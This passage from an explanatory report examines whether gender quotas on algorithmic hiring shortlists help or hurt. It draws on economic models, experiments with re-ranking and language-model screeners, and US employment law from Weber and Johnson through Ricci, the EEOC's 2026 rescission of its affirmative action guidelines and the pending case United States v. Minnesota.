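with *a* again the number of women per man. Suppose an employer made 20 hires from pools with 40 women to 60 men. If 8 of them were women, the estimate is 1, meaning no bias. If only 4 were women, it is about 1.6 when δ is 1, and about 1.9 when δ is 0.5. But the formula attributes the whole shortfall to bias. An unbiased employer whose female applicants had less of the experience it needed could make the same hires and get the same estimate.

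Another common check is how well women perform once hired, on the theory that a biased employer hires only exceptional women. An example from the same paper shows how this can mislead. Two university departments each interview one man and one woman a year, and every candidate is equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. The first department hires the woman only if she is worth more than twice as much as the man, and the women it hires are worth 10 on average. The second requires her to be worth more than three times as much, yet the women it hires average only 9. The stricter rule excludes a woman worth 13 who competes with a man worth 5, so the only women hired are those who competed with men worth 1.

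An employer learns more by trying people its scores would have rejected, and a quota makes it do this as a side effect. If interviews reliably establish who is qualified, the employer could compare the share of band B women found qualified with the predicted 50%. It would need to interview about 30 of them, or seven or eight shortlists with 4 such women on each, to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 50% from one of 75%. The comparison would be unreliable if the interviewers shared the bias in the scores.

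*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) examines a panel that revises its opinion of a group as it sees how good the selected members are. For such a panel, the rule reduces bias over time, and does so faster when there are many candidates for each place on the shortlist. If people learn like this, even a quota that overshoots at first may produce the evidence needed to set a better one.

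### Quotas and the decision to train

So far we have assumed that applicants' abilities are fixed. Over a longer period, people decide whether to acquire skills partly based on what they expect to gain from them. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows that a quota can, as a result, either make itself unnecessary or defeat its own purpose.

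In their model, two groups, such as men and women, start out identical and face the same training costs. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and set a pass mark for each group. If they believe that few women have trained, they demand a higher mark from women. Women then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, which confirms the employers' belief.

The reward for training depends on how much it improves a person's chance of getting the better job, and this is greatest when the pass mark is neither very high nor very low. These invented figures illustrate the point:

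| Pass mark | Trained people who pass | Untrained people who pass | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Very low | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

A quota requires employers to put the same share of each group into the better jobs, which usually means a lower passing mark for women. If the mark falls from very high to moderate, more women train, employers notice, and eventually both groups meet the same standard without the quota. But if employers still believe that few women have trained, they may need a very low mark to fill the quota. Women can then expect the job whether or not they train, so fewer train and employers keep their belief. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call the first outcome "benign" and the second "patronising".

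Coate and Loury prove that a quota can lower employers' opinion of a group, and that the lower opinion can be correct. If one group faces higher training costs from the start, a quota may also widen the gap in skills. They think rewarding workers directly for advancing is more reliable than forcing employers to promote them. Their model assumes fixed wages, though they doubt that this changes the result.

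Another alternative is to subsidise employers. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) had participants play firms and workers under conditions that led firms to discriminate against one group, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from that group. The subsidies varied in size and duration, but while in force they all had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated the discrimination. This is encouraging evidence of how firms behave while they are subsidised, but Coate and Loury worry about whether gains outlast the policy.

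Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, are more optimistic about temporary measures. They divide the labour market into an entry stage and a permanent stage. Firms must hire equal shares of each group at the entry stage, but can later hire whomever they like based on each worker's record of good and bad results. Workers pay for their own training, which costs more for people from a group with a poor reputation because such groups have less access to resources.

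The entry rule brings in more people from the disadvantaged group, and their good results improve the group's reputation. This makes training cheaper for the next generation, so more of them train. Hu and Chen show that the market reaches a stable state in which both groups do equally well. By then firms would hire equal shares even without the rule. Under some market conditions, this outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the unequal outcomes that arise without the rule.

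The two models differ mainly in what follows the quota. Coate and Loury's quota covers the good job, so a worker hired under a low standard already has the reward. In Hu and Chen's model, the worker still has to perform well to reach the permanent stage, which is harder without training. This suggests that a quota on traineeships or shortlists is less likely to discourage training than a quota on senior jobs. The support for this is weak because both results are theoretical and Hu and Chen also assume that the groups have equal ability. Their rule also binds every firm, whereas a single employer with a quota of 8 on one shortlist is unlikely to change a group's reputation or anyone's decision to train.

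### What people do with a balanced list

A quota on a shortlist affects hiring only if the people who read the list respond to it. There is less evidence than theory on whether they do.

LinkedIn began using its gender-balancing algorithm in its recruiter search in 2018. Parasurama and Ipeirotis report that the change had no significant effect on business measures such as the number of messages recruiters sent. This is evidence against the claim that a balanced ranking would make the product worse for LinkedIn's customers. LinkedIn's published results left unclear whether women got more messages, interviews or jobs. The results also date from the launch period, so they don't show how LinkedIn ranks candidates today.

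A quota seems to have the least effect in jobs where people hold the firmest ideas about who belongs in them, judging by laboratory studies of whom people choose. Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe an experiment in which Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) re-ranked candidates from TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs. The fairer rankings improved the prospects of under-represented candidates for some jobs, but the effect was weaker where people had persistent preferences about gender, as they did for help with moving house. In a similar study by Peng and colleagues (2019), changing the proportion of women among the candidates offset people's bias for some jobs but made no difference for urologists, gynaecologists or nannies.

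Both studies attribute the result to the people who choose. But Parasurama and Ipeirotis's own simulation, in which an unbiased manager hires one person from a balanced shortlist, suggests a different cause, which is agreement between the manager and the algorithm. Suppose women are 40% of applicants and as good as the men. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, a woman gets the job 40% of the time, with or without the balanced list. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the balanced list raises this to 50%. The rule can therefore add at most 10 percentage points, or at most 30 if women were 20% of applicants.

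To find out where real firms fall between these limits, the researchers trained one model to imitate the people who screened résumés and another to imitate the managers who hired. The modest gains they reported come from simulating hiring with these models. The simulation is more realistic than pure theory, but no firm changed its shortlists, and a real manager might react to an unusually balanced list in ways that past decisions don't reveal.

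Other models predict possible harm. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite Fershtman and Pavan (2021), in which adding minority candidates to the pool does nothing or backfires if employers judge those candidates less precisely. They also cite Lee and Waddell (2021), who found that when the people at two stages of hiring value diversity to different degrees, highly qualified candidates can become less likely to get the job, even if they would add to diversity.

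Language models now do some of the screening, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that they favoured women, which challenges the assumption in much of the older theory that the screener underrates them. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, with 40 women to 60 men, two finalists and δ at 1, reserving a place for a woman lowers the finalists' average potential when there is no bias. If the screener favours women, the rule will rarely change the list, because a woman will usually be on it already, but the swaps it does force will lower average potential more. An employer that set its quota to offset human recruiters' bias would need to measure the bias again after switching to a language model.

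The form of the screening can matter as much as the direction of the bias. Chen and Xiao found a disparity between backgrounds that disappeared once the models could declare ties. Allowing ties in such a screener may remove most of the disparity without a quota.

Language models may also weaken the effect of quotas on shortlists. If managers ask the same model for advice on the final choice, or follow its scores, their rankings will move closer to the one that produced the list. In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's model, a balanced shortlist has the least effect on who gets the job when those two rankings are most similar.

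## United States law: when a quota is intentional discrimination

In the United States, a quota can improve a shortlist and still be illegal. The main law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers most employers with at least 15 employees. It protects each applicant as an individual, so an employer can't defend against a rejected man's discrimination claim by showing that men as a group did well. A quota for women is lawful only under an exception that the Supreme Court created in *Weber* and *Johnson*, and the federal government is now asking the courts to end that exception.

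### Decisions "because of" sex

Section 703(a)(1) of Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone, or otherwise discriminate against them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Treating a person differently for one of these reasons is called disparate treatment, and it is illegal even if the employer means well. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that an employer breaks the law if it would have chosen differently had the person's sex been different, even if other factors also played a part.

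The quota of 8 women in the invented pool meets this description. Four men in band A lose their places, and each would certainly have had a place if he had been a woman with the same score. A fixed quota can also discriminate against women if more than 8 would have reached the shortlist on their scores. A minimum share avoids the discrimination against women but not the discrimination against men.

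Equal selection rates are not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the average doesn't show how long any one woman will live.

A tie-break preference is also disparate treatment, because sex determines which of the tied candidates is chosen. In *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996), a school board had to dismiss one of two equally senior teachers and kept the Black teacher for the sake of diversity. A federal appeals court held that the board had violated Title VII.

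A man left off the shortlist because of a quota has lost an interview, but perhaps not a job. This distinction helps the employer less because section 703(a)(2) forbids classifying applicants by sex in ways that tend to deprive them of employment opportunities. The Supreme Court also lowered the harm a worker must show in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), which held that an employee challenging a transfer must show some harm, but not significant harm.

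A target is harder to challenge because it need not change any decision. But an employer with a target can face government scrutiny both for the target and for disparities in its hiring. Desai and colleagues report that the Labor Department questioned Microsoft and Wells Fargo in 2020 about plans to double their numbers of Black leaders. At about the same time, Microsoft settled with the department for $3 million over hiring disparities against Asian applicants. Wider outreach is safer. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, distinguishes wider outreach from reserving opportunities for a group or narrowing the applicant pool. But outreach that excludes people can still lead to a lawsuit. According to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* (2026), the government sued Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast over a 2024 women's forum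 that left out male employees. The company argues that the forum widened its pool of candidates for promotion without affecting whom it chose.

### Imbalance does not require a preference

Under section 703(j), Title VII doesn't require an employer to prefer a group to correct a mismatch between its workforce and the local population or labour force. Congress added this in 1964 to reassure people who feared that the Act would force employers to adopt quotas. An employer whose shortlist has only 4 women therefore doesn't have to reserve places for more.

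Whether an employer may voluntarily reserve jobs for a group is a separate question. The majority in *Weber* noted that Congress wrote "require" in section 703(j), not "require or permit", and inferred that Congress meant to allow some voluntary plans. Justice Rehnquist replied in dissent that section 703(j) did not need to ban racial preferences because section 703(a) already did.

Rehnquist probably had the better argument on the Act's wording alone, but the majority relied mostly on its purpose. In a passage quoted by the law firm Dorsey, the majority said it would be "ironic indeed" if a law prompted by concern over racial injustice became the first to prohibit all voluntary efforts to undo segregation.

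### Race-norming and the ban of 1991

Section 703(l) is the part of Title VII that comes closest to describing an algorithm. It forbids employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress was reacting to state employment offices' use of the General Aptitude Test Battery, on which they ranked people only against others of their own race. The Labor Department had promoted this practice, known as race-norming, since 1981. Referring people by raw score would have sent employers few Black and Hispanic candidates. In 1986 the Justice Department objected that race-norming was illegal, and the two departments asked the National Research Council for a study.

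The council's committee supported continuing to adjust the scores in its 1989 report. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so many people with low scores could do the work well. Because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower scores on average, the test wrongly screened out a larger share of the able applicants in those groups. The score-only list in the invented pool fails equal opportunity in the same way.

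The committee's argument failed politically. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990, calling it a quota bill, and race-norming became an easy example of what the bill's opponents feared. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The ban applies even when an adjustment would make selection fairer by some statistical measure.

Courts have allowed at least one departure from the statute's wording. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a man who failed the FBI's fitness test complained that male trainees had to do 30 push-ups while female trainees had to do only 14. The appeals court held that an employer may set different physical standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for each sex to meet. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to a score for experience or skill.

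### Is an algorithm's score a test?

Title VII does not define "employment related tests". Some hiring software fits the phrase easily, such as the pymetrics games, and a scored video interview is similar to an oral exam. Software that scores résumés is a harder case, because the applicant hasn't taken a test.

An employer could argue that a test is something a person takes. Elsewhere in the 1991 Act, Congress used the broader term "employment practice", so it presumably chose "tests" to mean something narrower. On this view, section 703(l) bans race-norming of examinations, and other selection methods fall under section 703(a), where the *Weber* and *Johnson* exception is available.

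The reply is that a résumé scorer serves the same purpose as an aptitude test, because it turns evidence about an applicant into a number that the employer compares with a cut-off. Congress used a narrower phrase, "professionally developed ability test", in an older part of Title VII, which suggests that "employment related tests" covers more. If the phrase did not cover résumé scorers, an employer could escape the ban by having software infer a skill from a résumé instead of testing for it.

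The second argument seems stronger for any score that ranks applicants or decides who passes. An employer that relied on the difference between a résumé and an exam would take a considerable risk.

Even if the score is a test, the employer might not have altered it. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county gave a 25-part police exam and then counted only nine parts, chosen partly because they reduced the disadvantage to minority candidates. The appeals court found no violation of section 703(l), because the county scored everyone the same way. The ruling helps an employer that chooses one formula for all applicants partly for the results it produces, as in Cai's example of a college that reweights grades and test scores, but not an employer that gives men and women separate cut-offs.

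Reserved places fall between the two. The algorithm that takes the top 8 women leaves every score unchanged, but the last man selected comes from band A and the last woman from band B. A court could well find that men and women had different cut-off scores.

### Score bands in court

Courts have treated score bands more favourably. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), white firefighters argued that the city had race-normed its promotion exams by treating everyone within a range of scores as equal. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, rejected that argument. Judge Posner compared banding to a school's use of letter grades instead of marks out of 100, since both simplify scores by removing differences too small to be meaningful.

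But Posner warned that banding would be a forbidden form of race-norming if an employer adopted it to make lower Black scores seem higher. So an employer needs a reason for a band's width that is unrelated to who is in it, such as the test's margin of error. In the invented pool, candidates in band A have a 75% chance of being qualified and those in band B have a 50% chance, so merging the two bands would be hard to justify that way.

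The ruling on bands leaves open whether an employer can prefer women within a band. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let San Francisco use race as one factor when it promoted police officers from within a band. The court relied on section 116 of the 1991 Act, which preserves affirmative action "in accordance with the law". In *Cotter v. City of Boston* (2003), the First Circuit allowed the city to promote Black officers ahead of white officers with the same exam score. Both police departments had a history of litigation over discrimination, so a company without such a history can't assume that the same preference would be lawful.

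Assuming that the score counts as a test, the main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Does sex decide who is selected? | Does it breach section 703(l)? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points to women's scores | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking within each group | Yes | Yes |
| Reserved places | Yes | Arguably |
| Preference for women within a band | Yes, among people in that band | Probably not, if the band reflects real uncertainty |
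| One formula for everyone, chosen for its results | Disputed | Probably not |

A "yes" in the middle column means that the employer needs an exception to section 703(a).

### The conditions of *Weber* and *Johnson*

The exception covers some affirmative action, the US term for measures that favour an under-represented group to redress disadvantage. In *Weber*, only 5 of the 273 skilled workers at a Louisiana aluminium plant were Black, although about 39% of the local workforce was Black. Brian Weber, a white worker, sued after the plant gave reserved training places to Black workers with less seniority. In *Johnson*, a county transport agency had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs. It promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75.

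The Supreme Court upheld both plans. An employer that relies on such a plan must produce it, but the person suing must prove the plan is invalid. Here are the conditions the Court considered, applied to an algorithm that fills 8 of 20 shortlist places with women.

1. *There is a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category.* The Court compared the employer's workforce with the local labour force or, for skilled jobs, with the people qualified to do them. Having 4 women on a shortlist proves nothing about the workforce. A department with 10 women among 100 employees might qualify if women are 25% of the area's trained workers and the job has long been men's work. The employer would not need to prove that it had discriminated itself.

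2. *The plan's purpose is to correct that imbalance.* The school board in *Taxman* lost partly because it wanted diversity for its own sake. An employer that left a vendor's balancing feature switched on would have trouble here too, because it would never have identified an imbalance to correct.

3. *The plan does not unnecessarily harm other people's interests.* Nobody lost a job in either case, and Paul Johnson had no firm claim to the promotion because seven candidates were eligible. The 4 men whom the quota displaces lose only a chance at a job, so the shortlist stage helps the employer. Dismissals are at the other extreme. The New York Sun's *Federal Judge Dismisses Case Against Minneapolis Public Schools* reports that a judge threw out a federal challenge to a policy of laying off white teachers before Black teachers, but expressed "grave doubts" about whether the policy was legal.

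4. *The plan does not bar anyone completely.* Men get 12 of the 20 places, a larger share than the half that was open to white workers in *Weber*. A shortlist only for women would fail.

5. *The plan is temporary.* It can be used to reach a balanced workforce but not to maintain one. The agency in *Johnson* had set no end date, which the Court accepted because the plan reserved no positions. It suggested that a plan with reserved numbers might need an explicit one. Software that puts 8 women on every shortlist indefinitely would probably fail, so the employer would have to check its workforce regularly and switch the quota off once it reached its goal.

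6. *Qualifications still count.* In *Johnson*, the Court warned against "mere blind hiring by the numbers". It thought Joyce and Johnson were both well qualified, whereas the quota replaces men who have a 75% chance of being qualified with women who have a 50% chance. The algorithm would be easier to defend with a minimum score, so that it returned a reserved place to the general competition instead of giving it to a woman in band C.

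An employer that simply sets its software to select 8 women therefore has little chance of meeting these conditions. An employer that adopts the same number in a written plan, for a limited time and for a job that women have rarely held, has a reasonable argument under the two cases. Neither case involved an algorithm, and a court could give more weight to the fixed number than the Court did in *Weber*.

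Section 703(l) is a further obstacle. Congress passed it after both decisions, and neither employer in those cases had altered a test result. The agency promoted Joyce without changing her score of 73. An employer could cite section 116, as San Francisco did, to argue that lawful affirmative action is exempt from the ban. But a plan that depends on different cut-offs may not be "in accordance with the law".

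### Pressure from *SFFA* and *Ames*

The two recent Supreme Court decisions that opponents cite most often did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that lawyers at the time expected a chilling effect on employers, even though the ruling applied to universities.

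The Court's reasons transfer fairly easily to hiring. It objected that admissions are zero-sum, so a preference for some applicants counts against others, and that the universities had no clear point at which they would stop using preferences. A quota on a top-*k* list is zero-sum in the same way. Justice Gorsuch also noted in a concurring opinion that Title VII uses much the same words as Title VI, which covers federally funded universities.

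In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that she lost a promotion because of her sexual orientation. Some lower courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence at the start of such a case. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the same standard of evidence applies to everyone, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A man displaced by a quota can therefore sue on the same terms as a woman, but *Ames* did not decide whether an affirmative action plan justifies displacing him.

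The best argument against the two precedents is still the wording of section 703(a), which contains no exception for well-meant preferences. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court said that courts must follow Title VII's words even when other considerations favor a different result. But the Court is usually more reluctant to overrule its reading of a statute than of the Constitution, because Congress can correct a mistaken reading of a statute by amending it. Congress rewrote much of Title VII in 1991 and left both decisions in place. The Court may still overrule them, because it gives so much weight to the text.

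### The EEOC withdraws its guidelines

In 1979 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, issued guidelines on designing a voluntary affirmative action plan. According to the law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, an employer had to analyse its own practices, find a reasonable basis for acting, and take reasonable action. Paretti and Goldstein, in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*, add that plans had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored.

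The EEOC (2026) voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind the guidelines and a related section of its compliance manual, concluding that they conflicted with Title VII's text and with later Supreme Court decisions. The Justice Department had called them unlawful in an opinion earlier that month, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports.

In practice, the main thing employers lose is a defence under section 713(b) of Title VII. The defence lets an employer defeat a discrimination claim by showing that it acted in good faith on the EEOC's written guidance, even if the EEOC later withdrew the guidance or a court found it wrong. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that the defence still covers actions taken before the rescission but not later ones.

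The loss of the guidelines may have little effect while *Weber* and *Johnson* stand, since the EEOC said it could find no court decision in which the guidelines had ever protected an employer. It would matter more if the Supreme Court overruled those cases. An employer that had followed the guidelines in, say, 2025 could still use the defence for what it did then, but one that adopts the same plan today has only the two precedents to rely on and could be liable if they were overruled.

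Only the Supreme Court can overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, though Congress could change the result by amending Title VII. Until one of them acts, both decisions bind every lower court, whatever position the EEOC, the Justice Department or the president takes. DirectEmployers notes that the EEOC declined to say whether the decisions were still good law and deferred to the Justice Department. The agencies can still investigate and sue employers, which may deter many plans that a court would uphold.

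### *United States v. Minnesota*

The Justice Department argued in a lawsuit against Minnesota on 14 January 2026 that later Supreme Court decisions have ended the *Weber* and *Johnson* exception altogether. The law firm Venable (2026) considers the complaint noteworthy for this argument.

Minnesota's policy is much milder than a quota of 8 in 20. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. State of Minnesota* (2026) describes how agencies compare their staff with the local labour market and set hiring goals for under-represented groups, including women and several ethnic minorities. At the state's Department of Human Services, if a qualified candidate from one of those groups is available, a supervisor who wants to hire someone from outside those groups must explain why. The supervisor cannot make an offer until another office approves the explanation, which may rest on interview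 scores or other objective reasons.

The department also requires the supervisor to interview at least three candidates from under-represented groups if at least three are eligible. Applying this rule to women in the invented pool would change nothing, because the score-only list already has 4 women.

The Justice Department argues that staffing is "a zero-sum game" and that favouring one group therefore always means discriminating against another. It objects to the goals themselves as well as to the extra paperwork. If the courts accept this argument, an algorithm with a fixed quota would have no realistic defence. If Minnesota wins, the result might help employers with flexible goals but do little for those with quotas.

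As a fallback, the government argues that Minnesota's policy fails even under *Weber* and *Johnson*, because the state has identified no past or present discrimination and relies only on a mismatch between its workforce and the labour market. Minnesota says its plans correct a manifest shortage of qualified people from particular groups in specific jobs. The government's argument depends on a stricter test than the Court applied in *Johnson*, where the agency did not have to show that it had discriminated. But it would let the judges rule against Minnesota without questioning the precedents.

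On 1 September 2026 the government asked to narrow its complaint. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) explains that the new version would be a "facial challenge", which challenges the policy as written, not how the state applied it to particular people. The government would ask the court to declare the policy illegal and order the state to stop enforcing it, but would no longer seek relief for people who had already lost jobs or promotions.

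The government partly retreated by giving up remedies for individuals, but doing so also left fewer facts in dispute, which could bring the legal question to a decision sooner. A three-judge panel is hearing the case, and Townhall notes that this procedure allows a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The panel must follow *Weber* and *Johnson*, so a direct appeal is probably the government's quickest way to get them overruled.

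The docket published with Martire and Hefter's *United States v. State of Minnesota* (2026), a summary in a database of civil rights cases, shows that the government filed the amended complaint on 11 September after the two sides reached an agreement about it. Minnesota moved to dismiss on 9 October, and the government filed its opposition on 30 October. The court has scheduled a hearing for 16 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on whether the policy is legal.

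### Public employers, race and disability

Minnesota is a public employer, but both of the government's original claims rest on Title VII, so a Supreme Court ruling on them would affect private companies as well. Public employers must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Court did not consider in *Johnson*. To justify a racial preference, the employer needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored plan. A general history of discrimination in society is not enough. The test for a preference based on sex is somewhat easier, but the employer still needs an "exceedingly persuasive" justification.

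Courts have occasionally upheld quotas even under the stricter test. In *United States v. Paradise* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made Alabama's state police promote one Black trooper for every white trooper, as long as qualified Black candidates were available. The force had excluded Black troopers for decades and then resisted earlier court orders. A city that had only noticed an imbalance in its software's shortlists would have far weaker evidence to justify a quota.

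The equal protection guarantee does not bind private employers, but a racial quota exposes them to claims under section 1981, an 1866 law that bans racial discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, and protects white people too. Section 1981 applies to employers of any size and does not cap damages, while Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person even for the largest employers. Section 1981 does not cover sex, so it would apply to a quota of 4 Black applicants in the invented pool but not to the quota of 8 women.

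Courts have also applied the conditions from *Weber* and *Johnson* under section 1981. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court recognized the exception that these conditions define but found it too narrow to cover the contest, which probably broke the law because it completely barred everyone else.

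Disability law works differently. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans discrimination against people with disabilities and expressly rules out claims that someone was discriminated against for not having one. An employer can therefore reserve 2 of its 20 places for disabled applicants without breaching that Act, provided it doesn't use race or sex to choose among them.

Federal contractors used to have a numerical goal for employing disabled people, but the law firm Williams Mullen reports that the Labor Department published a rule ending it on 21 August 2026. Employers no longer have to pursue the goal, but they may still choose to prefer disabled applicants.

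## United States law: whether unequal outcomes can require or excuse a quota

An employer that drops its quota to avoid claims from rejected men can still face claims from rejected women. Title VII also restricts disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A woman who brings such a claim doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Unequal outcomes can therefore force an employer to justify or change its algorithm, but they almost never require a quota and rarely excuse one.

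### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These rules excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It didn't require the company to hire a set share of Black workers, and it allowed employers to keep tests that were related to the job.

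In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most people in the company's other jobs were white. The Court held that this comparison was not enough to support their claim. It reasoned that otherwise the only practical option for many employers would be to adopt racial quotas, so that no part of their workforce differed in racial makeup from the rest. The workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap and prove that the practice lacked a business justification.

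Congress reversed that last rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but still required workers to identify a specific practice. A case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The person suing proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

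Suppose Maria, the woman in band B, sues over the score-only list. She can start with the gap in selection rates. If the software combines hundreds of inputs, she can challenge the whole score, because the 1991 Act treats a process as one practice when nobody can separate its parts for analysis. The employer would reply that people in higher bands are more likely to be qualified. Maria could not win by proposing a quota of 8, which would select fewer qualified people and discriminate against men. She would have a stronger case if she found another model, perhaps one that uses work samples, that picks as many qualified people and more women.

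A court that finds a violation normally orders the employer to stop using the practice or replace it. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court warned that remedies that impose racial targets or quotas might raise constitutional questions.

An employer can't excuse a biased test by applying a quota later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a state agency's written promotion exam, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white candidates. The Court held that this was no defence to claims by the Black candidates who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals. An employer whose résumé scorer wrongly rejects women therefore can't make up for it by reserving interviews for other women.

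### What the four-fifths rule establishes

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Failing the rule is evidence of adverse impact, but this evidence matters only to the first of the three steps. An employer that passes can still lose the case.

The rule can flag a result that is due to chance when the numbers are small. If an employer picks two people from 6 men and 4 women and both are men, the women's selection rate is zero, but a random draw would pick two men a third of the time. The rule can also miss a disparity when the numbers are large. A system that selects 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 10,000 women passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts also consider statistical significance. In the invented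 pool, a random draw would put 4 or fewer women on the list about 3% of the time. That is a shortfall of about two standard deviations, roughly where courts begin to take a disparity seriously.

An employer could avoid the question by telling its software to select at least 7 women, the smallest number that passes the rule. The Court in *Wards Cove* worried that employers would be tempted to do this, but they can probably resist. In the study of four million applications through pymetrics, about a tenth of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, so employers were evidently not equalising the rates in every job.

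### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an employer that changed its promotion plans because exam results differed by race. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at between about a third and three-fifths of the white candidates' rates, well below the four-fifths threshold. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, so only 17 white and 2 Hispanic firefighters were eligible for immediate promotion.

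Some people warned the city that using the results would bring a disparate-impact suit, while others threatened to sue if it didn't use them. After several hearings, the board responsible for approving the results split evenly, so the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by 5 votes to 4. The city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race, which was disparate treatment even though it wanted to avoid liability. The city argued that a good-faith fear of liability should justify its decision, while the firefighters argued that it should have to prove an actual violation. The Court chose a standard between the two, under which an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case.

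New Haven did not meet that standard. The pass rates satisfied the first step of a disparate-impact case, but the city would have lost only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally good alternative. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed and observed firefighters to learn what the jobs involved, and the city had little evidence that any alternative would have worked as well.

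Two of the proposed alternatives resemble changes an employer might make to an algorithm. One was to give the oral exam more weight than the written exam. The Court found no evidence that the new weighting would be equally valid, and thought that making the change after the exam might breach section 703(l), the ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex. The other was to group scores into bands. The Court said the city would have broken the same ban if it had adopted bands after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher. These remarks cast some doubt on *Hayden*, the earlier case in which a county chose which parts of a police exam to count after candidates had taken it.

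But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. The employer may not announce a test, let people prepare for it and then throw out the results because of the successful candidates' race.

### Retraining a model and re-ranking a list

*Ricci* makes the timing of a correction important. This is how it probably applies to common changes to a hiring algorithm.

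| Change | Do the people affected already have results? | Likely position under *Ricci* |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting biased training labels before first use | No | Lawful |
| Choosing, before first use, the one of two equally accurate models that selects more women | No | Probably lawful |
| Retraining after an audit, for future applicants only | No | Probably lawful |
| Scrapping a finished ranking because it has too few women, then rescoring the same people | Yes | Needs a strong basis in evidence |
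| Replacing 4 men on a finished list with 4 women | Yes | Needs a strong basis in evidence, and may breach section 703(l) |
| Reserving 8 places for women from the start | No | Still disparate treatment |

Retraining a model on past applicants takes nothing from anyone, because those applicants are not competing for the new jobs and future applicants do not yet have scores to lose. The later case *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013) supports this reading. A federal appeals court ruled against a white police captain who had done well on a promotion exam that the city then replaced. The court distinguished the city's general overhaul of the exam from New Haven's decision to discard one set of results.

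Re-ranking a list of real applicants is much closer to what New Haven did, and arguably worse, because the software replaces particular men with particular women. In the invented pool, the employer would have no strong basis in evidence because the scores are accurate. Its position would improve if an audit showed that the score underrated women in band B, so that a list with 8 women was just as good. Even then, retraining the model would be safer than requiring 8 women on the list.

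Even if an employer reserves 8 places for a group before anyone applies, the quota is lawful only if it falls under the exception for affirmative action plans in *Weber* and *Johnson*.

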